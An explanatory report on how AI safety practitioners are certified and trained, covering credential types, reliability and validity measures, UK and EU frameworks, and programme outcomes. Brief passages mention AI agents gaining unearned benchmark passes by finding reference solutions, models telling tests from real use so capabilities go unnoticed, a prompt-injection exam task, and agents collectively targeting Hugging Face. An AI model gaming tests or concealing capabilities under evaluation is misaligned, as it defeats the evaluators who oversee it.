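# Certifying AI safety practitioners: how competence is assessed and whether self-rated readiness matches skill

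## What a credential claims and how competence is measured

AI safety practitioners work to find, reduce or check risks from AI systems. Companies, governments and professional associations have begun to train and examine them and give them credentials, so that employers and clients can tell who is able to do the work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that about 12,500 people work in the UK's AI assurance sector, which measures and vouches for the trustworthiness of AI systems. Firms in that sector mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use to them. The government wants to build a profession around this work and eventually introduce a certification or registration scheme.

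How much a credential should count depends on what the issuer checked and whether people who pass go on to do better work.

### Who the practitioners are

The field has roughly five groups, and one person can belong to several.

- Safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how to detect or prevent the failures. An example task is to review a developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job notice from a UK government body that studies risks from advanced AI, lists this among the duties.
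- Evaluators measure what a system can do and how it behaves. They might read the transcripts of an AI agent's test runs to look for cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concerns AI tools that help evaluators with this reading.
- Red-teamers attack a system on purpose to find its weak points. In the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, another 2026 job notice, one listed project is to test a model's safeguards against misuse and write a report that the developer can act on.
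- AI security staff protect AI systems, and the organisations that run them, from attackers. A vacancy at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, calls for someone who can work out how a language model changes an organisation's attack surface, meaning the points at which an attacker could get in.
- AI auditors check a system against a law, a standard or a policy. One of the four practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of how people and AI tools share audit work, checks systems against an internal Responsible AI policy and rates the severity of reported failures.

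Job titles are a poor guide to these groups. All four people in that study worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. The research scientist chose which risks a red team should probe, the compliance lead ran safety tests before release, and a programme manager was responsible for the red-teaming rules. An "AI auditor" credential therefore has to list the tasks it covers, since employers will disagree about what an auditor does.

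### Certificates, certification, registration and accreditation

A training certificate shows that someone completed a course. Some issuers give one to everybody who attended, so it is only a claim of attendance. Others set a test at the end, and their certificates are a claim that the holder learned what that particular course taught. *Certificate vs Certification*, guidance from the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, which accredits credentialing programmes, distinguishes between these two kinds of certificate.

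Certification is independent of any course. The certifying body assesses a person's existing knowledge and skills, however they were acquired, against a standard fixed in advance. According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010), the process is voluntary and the credential is time-limited. The international standard for bodies that certify people, which Europe adopted unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026), defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". It defines the scope of a certification as the jobs, roles or functions that the certified person can perform competently. The certifying body is therefore claiming that the holder can currently do a named job. To keep that claim current, certifying bodies require periodic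 recertification, and they can suspend or withdraw the credential.

The same standard also uses "certificate" for the document that a certified person receives. Someone who says "I have a certificate in AI safety" may therefore mean either kind of certificate, or that they attended a webinar.

Registration puts a person on a professional authority's list after the authority has assessed their skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, as happens in regulated professions such as dentistry and law. Registration is partly a claim about conduct, since members must keep to those standards. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, has called for registration of AI assurance professionals. In 2025 the UK government thought an immediate move to a regulated industry body might be premature.

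Accreditation is a claim about the certifier. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, drawing on the international vocabulary, defines it as a third party's formal confirmation that a body is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of checking. The holder of an accredited certification benefits only indirectly, because someone has checked the certifier. Some certifications lack accreditation. *ANAB Accreditation*, a page from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists four privacy certifications accredited under the 17024 standard, but not the IAPP's AI governance credential. The UK government's roadmap found that AI assurance certifications already existed, that their quality was difficult to ascertain, and that none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. A certification without accreditation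 may still be good, but outsiders have less evidence to judge it by.

Accreditation probably matters most where one organisation both teaches and examines, which is a natural arrangement in a field with few experts. The final draft of ISO's 17024 standard, *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons*, treats this arrangement as a threat to impartiality. It permits the arrangement only if the body shows that its certification work is independent of its teaching, does not imply that its own course makes certification easier or cheaper, and does not require that course when an equivalent exists elsewhere.

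### Four ways to measure the same person

Suppose an AI agent has passed 80 of 100 coding tasks, and an evaluator must judge whether to trust the result. The agent may have passed some tasks without doing the intended work, for instance by finding the reference solution in a project's version history. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call these unearned passes in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The evaluator has to read the record of each run, decide which passes count, and state what conclusions the remaining score supports.

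An employer could find out in four ways whether this evaluator is competent.

Self-report takes the least effort. The employer asks, "How confident are you, from 1 to 7, that you could spot an invalid test result?" The answer records the person's belief about their skill, which may be accurate, but the question doesn't test it.

A knowledge test consists of questions with right answers, usually multiple choice, such as which of four conditions would inflate a benchmark score. It is quick to mark and hard to bluff, but it can miss the skill that matters. A person may know that leaked answers inflate scores and still overlook a leak in a long transcript. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of tests and questionnaires about AI skills, gives a similar example, in which someone who can answer conceptual questions about language models may still accept an agent's report that it has finished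 as proof that the required checks ran.

A scenario task reproduces a piece of the job. For example, an employer gives the evaluator 20 transcripts, six of which contain a planted shortcut, and counts how many shortcuts the evaluator finds and how many honest passes the evaluator wrongly rejects. Both counts are needed because an evaluator who rejects every transcript will find all six shortcuts. Building such a task takes expert time, and the planted shortcuts may be easier to spot than real ones.

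Ratings of real work come closest to the job. A supervisor or panel grades the evaluator's past reports, or checks for flaws found later that the evaluator should have caught. But evaluators are hard to compare this way because they work on different models with different amounts of help. Raters may also favor an evaluator they know and like, and they can't account for flaws that nobody has found. Employers often combine methods. For its research post, the AI Security Institute asks for a track record of relevant, high-quality work, and candidates can then expect a technical assessment and several interviews.

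Scenario tasks and work ratings both require someone to know what good work looks like, which is particularly difficult in AI safety. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", so examiners don't yet have a settled standard for marking an evaluator's work.

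### Reliability

An exam is reliable if it gives a person about the same score on another day, with another version of the questions or with another examiner. When an exam is unreliable, scores depend partly on luck.

Luo and colleagues ran into the examiner problem on a task almost identical to the evaluator's. Two of them independently labelled 39 agent runs as legitimate or unearned passes, and they agreed on 34, or 87%. Raters who give most cases the same label will often agree by chance, and the kappa statistic corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Their kappa was 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 83% of cases. The same person was the harsher judge in every disagreement. If these two were marking a practical exam, a borderline candidate's result could depend on which of them marked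 it.

For tests with many questions, researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which is closer to 1 when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the rest. Verí reports an alpha of .83 for AICOS, a 51-question test of AI literacy that its developers gave to 514 German-speaking adults, and .71 for a 12-question version. Shorter tests are usually less reliable by this measure.

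A measure can be reliable and still be useless for assessing competence. If supervisors all reward long reports, their ratings will agree closely but will reflect length rather than skill.

### Validity, correlation and AUC

The CEN-CENELEC text defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what it is intended to measure, as defined by the certification scheme. A scheme intended to test knowledge of regulations can therefore fully meet this definition without establishing whether certificate holders are good at finding faults in AI systems.

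Content validity is the extent to which an exam covers the tasks of the job. An exam made up of definitions has poor content validity for an evaluator who mostly reads transcripts, however well written the questions are. Experts usually judge content validity by comparing the exam with a list of the job's tasks. None of the 24 empirical publications that Verí reviewed contained a validated test of individuals that covered all the decisions involved in supervising an AI agent, such as what access to grant it, when to stop it and what to accept as evidence that it has finished.

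The other two kinds usually use a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two scores rise and fall together. For example, five evaluators could have test scores from 1 to 5, and their supervisors could later give their work either of two sets of ratings.

| Evaluator | Test score | Work rating, version 1 | Work rating, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
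| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 |

For each person, take the distance of the test score from its average (3) and multiply it by the distance of the work rating from its average (also 3). In version 1 the five products are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. Divide by 10, the total that a perfect match would give, and the correlation is r = 0.8. In version 2 the products are 2, 0, 0, 2 and -4, so r = 0. Four of the five people in version 2 line up perfectly with their test scores, and evaluator E alone cancels the pattern, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from very small groups. (When the two columns differ in spread, the divisor is the square root of the product of their summed squared distances. Researchers who correlate rank orders instead of raw scores write ρ in place of r.)

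Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same thing. AICOS scores correlated at r = .58 with another objective test of AI knowledge, which means the two sets of scores shared about a third of their variation. AICOS scores correlated at r = .04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy, a shared variation of less than 0.2%. The self-ratings and the test evidently measured different things, at least in this sample of adults from the general population rather than safety practitioners.

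Predictive validity is how closely test scores track later performance. Employers care about this kind of validity most, and it is the hardest to establish. Someone has to test people, wait, and then measure their work reliably. Usually only the people who passed can be measured, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance (researchers call this range restriction).

When an outcome is a plain yes or no, such as admission to a programme, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a programme admitted two applicants, who scored 80 and 55 on a test, and rejected five, who scored 70, 60, 58, 50 and 40. That makes ten pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant. The applicant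 with 80 outscored all five rejected applicants and the applicant with 55 outscored two, so the admitted applicant has the higher score in 7 of the 10 pairs, and the AUC is 0.70. This measures how well the test matches the selectors' decisions. If the selectors chose badly, a test that matched their decisions perfectly would have an AUC of 1 but would be useless as a guide to who can do the job.

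Researchers have collected very little evidence of this kind on certified AI safety practitioners. Most of it comes from tests of general AI literacy, one research fellowship's admission records, experiments with software developers, and older licensed professions, and each of those groups differs from safety practitioners in ways that could change the findings. Anyone who issues or relies on a credential in this field needs to know which of the four measures predict how well a person will do the work, and whether people who say they are ready can do it.

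## What laws and competency frameworks ask of practitioners

Governments, standards bodies and professional associations have begun to write down what people who check AI systems should know and be able to do. Most of their texts list broad areas of knowledge, such as risk management or machine learning, but few include a way to assess whether a particular person has that knowledge. In the UK, the list of skills is still in development.

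### Why the UK chose to certify people

In 2025 the UK government looked for ways to help buyers of AI assurance, who can't easily tell good work from bad. Technical standards for AI systems were unfinished, and some of the tools on sale were of doubtful quality. The government cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. It compared three remedies, which differ in whether they assess the assurance method, the firm or the individual practitioner.

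Process certification covers the method a firm uses. A firm that tests the accuracy of its clients' models could, for example, get its testing procedure certified, so that clients would know that audits by any two certified firms had followed comparable steps. The government objected partly on practical grounds. Certifying IT security products under a scheme called the Common Criteria takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. Assurance firms also combine their methods differently for each client, so it is hard to say which process the certificate should cover. Certification also risked suggesting that experts agree on a method when they don't, and making it harder for firms to switch when a better one appeared.

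Accreditation applies to the firm. The government thought that assurance firms offer too many different services for one set of requirements to fit them all, and it considered certifying how a firm manages its work the most feasible near-term option. UKAS was already piloting something similar with the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to completing the process and 12 more were pursuing applications. A company with one of these certificates has shown a certifier its policies and procedures, but its clients still don't know whether the employee who reads the test results does so competently.

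Professionalisation means assessing individual practitioners through certification, registration or both. The government judged that this had the greatest potential in the near term. Firms could show clients that they employ qualified people, and newcomers would have a recognised way into the work. One precedent is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard for assessing security workers' competence and a set of specialisms they can develop in. The government suggested starting with AI auditing, which is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

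The government described professional certification as an opportunity for someone to develop their knowledge, and said it could assure quality by requiring accredited trainers to deliver the schemes. That is closer to a training certificate than to certification under the 17024 standard. It could make the certificate weaker evidence of competence, because an accredited trainer can teach a course well and still pass everyone who finishes it.

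### What the UK consortium has produced

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to carry out the plan. BCS leads it, and the other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society. The government convened the group for an initial year.

BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* divides the work into five strands. The skills strand has to "define the skills, knowledge and competencies required to practise AI assurance effectively", drawing on existing frameworks in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. Another strand is writing a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process, since BCS sees a professional register as a likely way for people to show that they follow the code. The other three cover the information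 auditors need from clients; data standards and international recognition; and the profession's long-term future, including the choice between certification and registration.

The outputs due in the first year don't include an exam, a practical task or a procedure for reviewing past work. That order is reasonable, because examiners need to know which skills matter before they can write a test. But the register could open before any test exists. If people could join just by agreeing to the code, clients would learn only what members had promised about their conduct, not how well they work. The consortium is still designing the process and could add a check on competence.

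The consortium was still drafting the code and the skills framework in the autumn. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September summit held by the UK technology industry's trade association, described both as underway and listed "no agreed competency framework" among the sector's problems. The organisers planned to compare the emerging framework with practitioners' experience. At the start of December, the announcement of techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* still described the consortium as "driving work on the profession" and mentioned no finished framework. techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so it would probably have mentioned one. In June, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* had predicted that a certification scheme would follow these first pieces of work and would probably begin with auditing.

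In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had convened the consortium. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and split other functions among several departments, but did not name AI assurance. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, kept the AI brief and gained a seat in cabinet, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. The consortium's work therefore probably still has a sponsor, though a reorganisation of this size could delay it.

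### What an AI auditor should know

The people writing the skills framework can build on a study of AI auditors' skills, which the UK government carried out with the Alan Turing Institute and summarised in its roadmap. The study used auditing as an example of what assurance work requires. Every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, regulation, ethics, and the sector where the system operates. Auditors also have to evaluate both a system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society. Governance audits depend more on leadership and strategy, while technical assessments require deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

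Suppose a hospital wants an audit of a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A governance auditor might ask who can overrule the ranking and what happens after a complaint. A technical assessor might test whether the system underrates the urgency of older patients. Both need to know enough about emergency care to recognise a dangerous mistake. A single exam for both jobs would either fail good governance auditors on technical questions or leave out most of the technical assessor's work.

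The researchers also compared these skills with occupational standards, the official descriptions of what people in particular jobs must be able to do. They found the skills scattered across the standards, none of which explicitly covers AI audit or details the combination of skills it requires. An aspiring AI auditor could learn parts of the job from the IAPP's AI governance programme, or from training in cybersecurity, data science or internal audit, but has no clear route into the job.

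As summarised, the findings list the subjects an auditor must know but not how well the auditor must know them. "Specialist knowledge across different sectors" could mean that a hospital's auditor has read its clinical guidelines or has spent ten years as a nurse. An examiner would have to choose between these meanings before writing any questions, and the choice would determine who can pass.

In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from the chartered accountancy body ICAEW, Dan Howl of BCS gives "a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability" as an example of the knowledge that underpins competence. A written exam could easily test this. A practitioner in the same article says that "there's no university course for this" and that people teach themselves. Employers therefore can't rely on a relevant degree, which makes an independent test more useful to them.

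Competency frameworks written for other workers are a poor substitute for one written for AI safety practitioners. The *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework*, launched in the UK in May 2024, covers the skills employees need to use AI in a business, but someone may use a system well without knowing how to look for its hidden faults.

### Competence duties in EU law

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The 2024 wording of Article 4, which the amendments replaced, required companies that develop or use AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who deal with them. Companies had to consider what their staff already knew and whom the systems would affect. The duty covered office workers who use a chatbot as well as safety practitioners. Under the European Commission's guidance on that wording, companies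 did not have to measure their employees' knowledge or obtain a certificate. A company could plausibly have met the duty by running a suitable course and keeping a record of it, without checking whether anyone had understood the material.

The 2024 Act sets a more specific requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 26, a company that uses one of these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14 adds that these people should be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

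An employer could observe most of these abilities in a scenario task, for instance by adding some wrong recommendations to a recruiter's queue and scoring the recruiter's decisions. The Act doesn't require such a test, and it leaves the company to decide how much competence is "necessary".

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) applies more directly to AI safety practitioners. Developers of general-purpose models can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, and its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced models. Signatories agree that their evaluation teams will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. The code's examples of suitable evidence include a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience, the design of a published or widely used evaluation method, and three years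 of work in a relevant field.

Anyone can check this evidence quickly, and some of it is informative. Having designed a widely used evaluation method is some evidence of good work, because other researchers have usually scrutinised the method. A doctorate in virology is much weaker evidence that someone can tell whether a model has shown its full ability on a test of biological knowledge. Under the code, developers should also use independent outside evaluators in many cases, but a developer may go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Because there is no accepted credential, the developer makes the first judgement about who is qualified to check its model.

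### AI security in the US workforce framework

The NICE framework, maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a shared vocabulary for describing cybersecurity jobs. Employers use it to write job descriptions and teachers use it to plan courses. One of its competency areas, AI security, covers protecting AI systems from cyberattacks, containing the systems where organisations use them, and reducing threats from AI when the system or its users have malicious intent.

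This is closer to a job than "AI literacy" is, because each part suggests tasks that an examiner could set. For instance, an examiner could give a candidate an AI agent with access to a company's email and ask them to find a way for an outsider's message to take control of the agent. The framework doesn't prescribe that task or a pass mark, so one employer may test candidates for a day while another advertising for the same competency area reads their CVs.

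| Text | Operative requirement | Method for assessing a person |
|---|---|---|
| UK government roadmap | A future certification or registration scheme for assurance professionals | None yet |
| BCS plan for the consortium | "Skills, knowledge and competencies" for assurance work, still to be defined | None yet; a register is likely for the code of ethics |
| Turing research on auditors, as summarised in the roadmap | Knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and the sector | None |
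| EU AI Act, Article 4 (2024 wording) | "A sufficient level of AI literacy" | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (2024 wording) | "The necessary competence, training and authority" | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Technical expertise combined with knowledge of the risk | Review of qualifications and experience; no test |
| NICE framework, AI security | Ability to protect and contain AI systems and counter malicious use | None prescribed |

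### The case for professionalising now

Much of the evidence about whether this field is ready for certification comes from interviews. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports interviews with 15 people with experience of auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training. Nearly all of them favoured some form of certification or accreditation. The group was small and some members had a stake in certification schemes, so their support is weak evidence that certification would work. Their doubts are more informative, because most of them wanted it to succeed.

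The main argument for introducing a credential now is that clients already have to choose auditors. techUK reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before they buy into companies, insurers consider it in coverage decisions, and procurement teams increasingly write AI governance into contracts. All of them rely on auditors whose skill they can't easily judge. A credential could exclude people who lack basic knowledge, even if it couldn't identify the best auditors.

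Waiting is also risky because private schemes already exist. Several organisations listed by Groves and colleagues train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes, and many of the interviewees thought their own organisation was best placed to do the certifying. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted public body to judge quality, people whose main motives lie elsewhere could capture the industry. They argue that the lack of definitive evidence on which assurance activities work is a reason to design schemes that can change, but not a reason to delay.

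*AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a September speech by Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS. Logan said that societies built up qualifications and oversight for doctors, lawyers and engineers after learning, sometimes painfully, what happens without them. Logan also pointed to recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July when about 700 OpenAI agents together targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Logan said that four out of five members in a BCS survey wanted recognised ethical training or certification.

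The survey shows demand among members of a body that would help run the profession, but it doesn't show that certificates improve anyone's work. The July incident shows that someone needed to check those systems better. Certified staff might still have missed the problem, especially if their exam had covered mostly law and governance.

### The case that certification is premature

The UK government was cautious about a regulated professional body because assurance is new, its boundaries with data science, cybersecurity and privacy are unclear, and a professional scheme depends on courses and qualifications that mostly don't exist yet. The interviews in *Going pro?* suggest there is a more basic problem than missing courses.

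Practitioners don't agree on what the job is. Groves and colleagues found broad agreement that assurance workers need technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but less agreement on what they should do with it. Interviewees even defined "evaluation" differently. Some with a background in financial services thought "audit" should keep its strict regulatory meaning, while others used it as convenient shorthand with clients. Examiners have to choose between these views. If they choose arbitrarily, people will learn the examiners' version and employers may mistake it for the consensus.

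Certifying individuals rather than teams also creates problems. The interviewees thought it unlikely that one person would have deep expertise in all three areas, and preferred teams of specialists. A certificate that requires some competence in each area would favour generalists with shallow knowledge. Specialists each certified in one area might still work badly together, for instance if the lawyer can't explain a legal requirement clearly enough for the engineer to turn it into a test. Clients would therefore have to judge the team as well.

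The work also changes quickly. One interviewee described evaluation practices for AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that estimate is roughly right, an evaluator certified on chatbots a few years ago learned only a small part of what evaluating agents requires. Rigorous certification takes a long time to develop, so an exam could be partly out of date by the time candidates first take it. Recertification would help only if the certifying body updated the exam fast enough.

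A weak credential could even mislead employers and holders. Experienced practitioners may not bother with it, since clients already trust them, so most holders would be beginners and employers might come to read the certificate as a sign of inexperience. Someone with a general AI assurance certificate might also feel qualified to approve a medical system and miss a danger that a specialist in medical devices would have caught. Groves and colleagues consider this potentially worse than a loss of confidence in the certificate, because an unsafe system could go into use with an auditor's approval.

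New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of how a narrow legal requirement can shape auditors' work. The law requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes a measure called the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. A tool that picked 50 men and 50 women at random would score 1.0 but be useless for finding good candidates. An auditor can become skilled at calculating this ratio without learning to recognize a tool that doesn't work. Some interviewees still saw the law as progress because it made audits normal. Others worried that even a short period under an inadequate standard would turn assurance into a box-ticking exercise and damage the profession's reputation.

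### What the dispute turns on

Both sides accept that current knowledge is incomplete but disagree about what will happen to a flawed first version. Supporters expect practitioners to improve it as they learn, while sceptics expect it to become fixed, because training companies will sell courses for it and certificate holders will resist changes that devalue their certificates. The interviews can't settle this because no scheme in this field has run long enough for anyone to see which happens.

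A second disagreement is whether the job has a stable core. Statistics and the ability to explain a finding clearly will probably be useful for years, while knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses may last only months. A certificate limited to the stable parts would stay valid for longer but might miss most of what makes an evaluator good. One interviewee wanted something general enough to imply competence as the field changes, and precise enough to have "any meaning at all".

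Groves and colleagues recommend certification in modular tracks, and one of their interviewees suggested separate layers for newcomers and experienced practitioners. With modules, a certifying body could replace the part on AI agents without revising the part on statistics, and a client could see that an auditor has passed the finance module but not the healthcare one. Two interviewees also wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who violate professional norms. These are sensible responses to obsolescence and overconfidence, but they don't help much with the lack of agreement about good practice, since someone still has to decide what counts as a correct answer in each module.

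The consortium could reduce that problem while it writes the skills framework by pairing each skill with something an examiner can observe. An examiner has to guess whether a candidate "understands bias testing", but can see whether the candidate calculates the impact ratio from a hiring tool's results and identifies when there are too few applicants to draw a conclusion. Defining skills this way would also expose disagreements early. If experienced auditors can't agree on when a sample is too small, the profession isn't yet ready to examine anyone on that skill.

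## How organisations train people in AI safety and judge the result

Someone who wants to work in AI safety can take a free two-hour online course, spend five weeks coding in London or compete for a paid research fellowship. Since the field has no agreed competency framework, each provider decides what to teach and how to judge whether people learned it.

Training managers often sort the evidence about a course into four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor, proposed in the 1950s. For a course that teaches evaluators to spot unearned passes in an AI agent's transcripts, the levels would be:

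- Reaction: whether participants liked the course and thought it useful.
- Learning: what they know or can do at the end that they couldn't at the start, such as finding planted shortcuts that they missed on the first day.
- Behaviour: whether they work differently afterwards, for instance by reading the transcripts before they report a score.
- Results: whether the outcomes of the work improve, for instance because fewer misleading scores reach the people who decide on a release.

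Evidence at the same level can vary in quality. A provider can measure learning with a test or by asking people how much they feel they learned, and behaviour by inspecting someone's work or by asking them about it. AI safety providers mostly rely on what people report about themselves.

### What participants do and what they take away

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship in which fellows carry out a project under an experienced researcher, often from an AI company or a government body. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, and about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round. The autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, until 4 December. MATS offered its fellows $5,000 a month, housing and meals, plus $8,000 a month for computing.

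Fellows leave with research they can show employers and, if things went well, a reference from their mentor. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, former fellows graded each fellow's research plan against a rubric, and the audience graded a ten-minute talk by each fellow. The median marks were 76 out of 100 for the plans and 86 for the talks. The plan grades and mentors' endorsements helped decide who could stay for a longer second phase.

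ARENA is a five-week course in London for people who can already program. Participants work through coding exercises, mostly in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, they spend a week each on interpretability (studying a model's internal workings to understand how it produces its answers), reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations. In the last week they do a small project of their own. For the course that ended in June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications and screened applicants with a coding test and interviews, and 26 people finished.

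BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course that people take over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion led by an AI safety expert. The course description lists no exam. BlueDot Impact has an attendance policy and issues completion certificates that people can share publicly. It also has a two-hour introductory course that people take alone, which ends with the unit *How can I help make AI go well*. Anyone who completes all the exercises gets a certificate to post on social media.

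Other courses require a little more. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* requires people to attend its first phase and submit something from a personal project. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, which lists programmes built around one textbook, gives the common requirements as 80% attendance, reading and active discussion, and a final project. These are all training certificates, but those that require a project are somewhat more informative because an employer can ask to see it.

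### Ratings at the end of a course

ARENA surveyed its participants before the course and on the last day. On average, they rated their enjoyment 8.8 out of 10 and the teaching 8.7. Feedback like this helps organisers fix practical problems, such as bedrooms without air conditioning in a heatwave, but people can enjoy a course and learn little from it.

To measure learning, ARENA asked participants to rate their own skill or confidence from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table gives some of the averages.

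| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in general | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Building a DQN agent (a standard reinforcement learning exercise) | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Evaluations in general | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation of a language model | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Building a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) | 6.6 | 9.2 |

These gains almost certainly reflect some real learning. People who have just built an agent can probably build another more easily than they could have a month earlier, but the ratings don't measure how good the second agent would be.

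In the evaluations week, participants' confidence in designing evaluations rose by about three points, to 8.1. But they often felt that the exercises gave them less immediate feedback than earlier weeks on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. This is a reason to doubt their self-ratings, because people who are unsure what a strong evaluation looks like can't reliably rate their ability to design one.

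Another weakness of before-and-after ratings is that people's idea of the scale can change. A beginner might start at 5, learn a great deal, and finish at 5 because they now see how much there is to know. In the summer 2023 MATS cohort, two fellows rated their understanding of the main research agendas a point lower at the end than at the start. They may have realised how little they had known, or forgotten material from the start of the programme while concentrating on one project. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

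ARENA tries to correct for this by asking people at the end how accurate their first ratings were. In June, most thought they had been broadly accurate, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated. In the previous cohort, which finished in February, the three groups were roughly equal in size. The question is sensible, but the answers are also self-ratings. ARENA already tests applicants' coding, so it could plausibly set a short practical task on the first and last days, such as finding the flaws in a badly designed evaluation.

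In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, fellows rated their own technical depth about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale after the programme than before it. Mentors also assessed 56 fellows and thought that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. Mentors have seen the fellows' research up close and know what good research looks like, so their assessments are better evidence than the fellows' own ratings. But the assessments are still predictions, and mentors may be generous about fellows they chose themselves.

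### Careers after the course

Providers also count how many alumni work in the field. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, that around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team, and that its fellows have co-authored more than 160 papers. Papers are fairly good evidence of behaviour, since other researchers can read them and judge the work. A job title is weaker evidence, because it shows that an employer hired the person, but not that they do the job well or that the programme contributed.

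Counting the participants who have jobs can overstate a course's effect. At the end of ARENA's June course, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, and ARENA described the cohort's career outcomes as exceptional. But all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had started because the person was at ARENA. Only those two processes can be credited to the course so far, although more may follow as other participants hear back from employers.

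BlueDot has tried to separate its own effect from what people would have done anyway. By 2024, 123 graduates of its 2022 alignment course, 37% of the cohort, were working roughly full time on AI safety. Eighteen of them already were when they started the course, which leaves 105. From survey answers and people's earlier career plans, BlueDot estimated that 20 of these would not be in the field without the course, and it thought the course had helped the other 85 get there sooner or find better opportunities. The difference between 123 and 20 is a good reason to distrust any placement figure that comes without such an estimate. The estimate is uncertain, because it depends partly on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done.

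In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including these three. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort started. BlueDot's headline claims included that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define such a role, give the number of graduates or explain its method. The specialist estimated that at least $70 million had gone into programmes of this kind. In the programmes' defence, most are small, short and run by people with no training in evaluation.

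The audit found MATS to be among the most transparent programmes, but an earlier survey of MATS alumni illustrates the main difficulty in interpreting placement rates. In it, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without the programme, in which case a high placement rate would mostly reflect good selection. Even if the programme did get someone a job, it added no researcher to the field if the laboratory would otherwise have hired somebody equally good.

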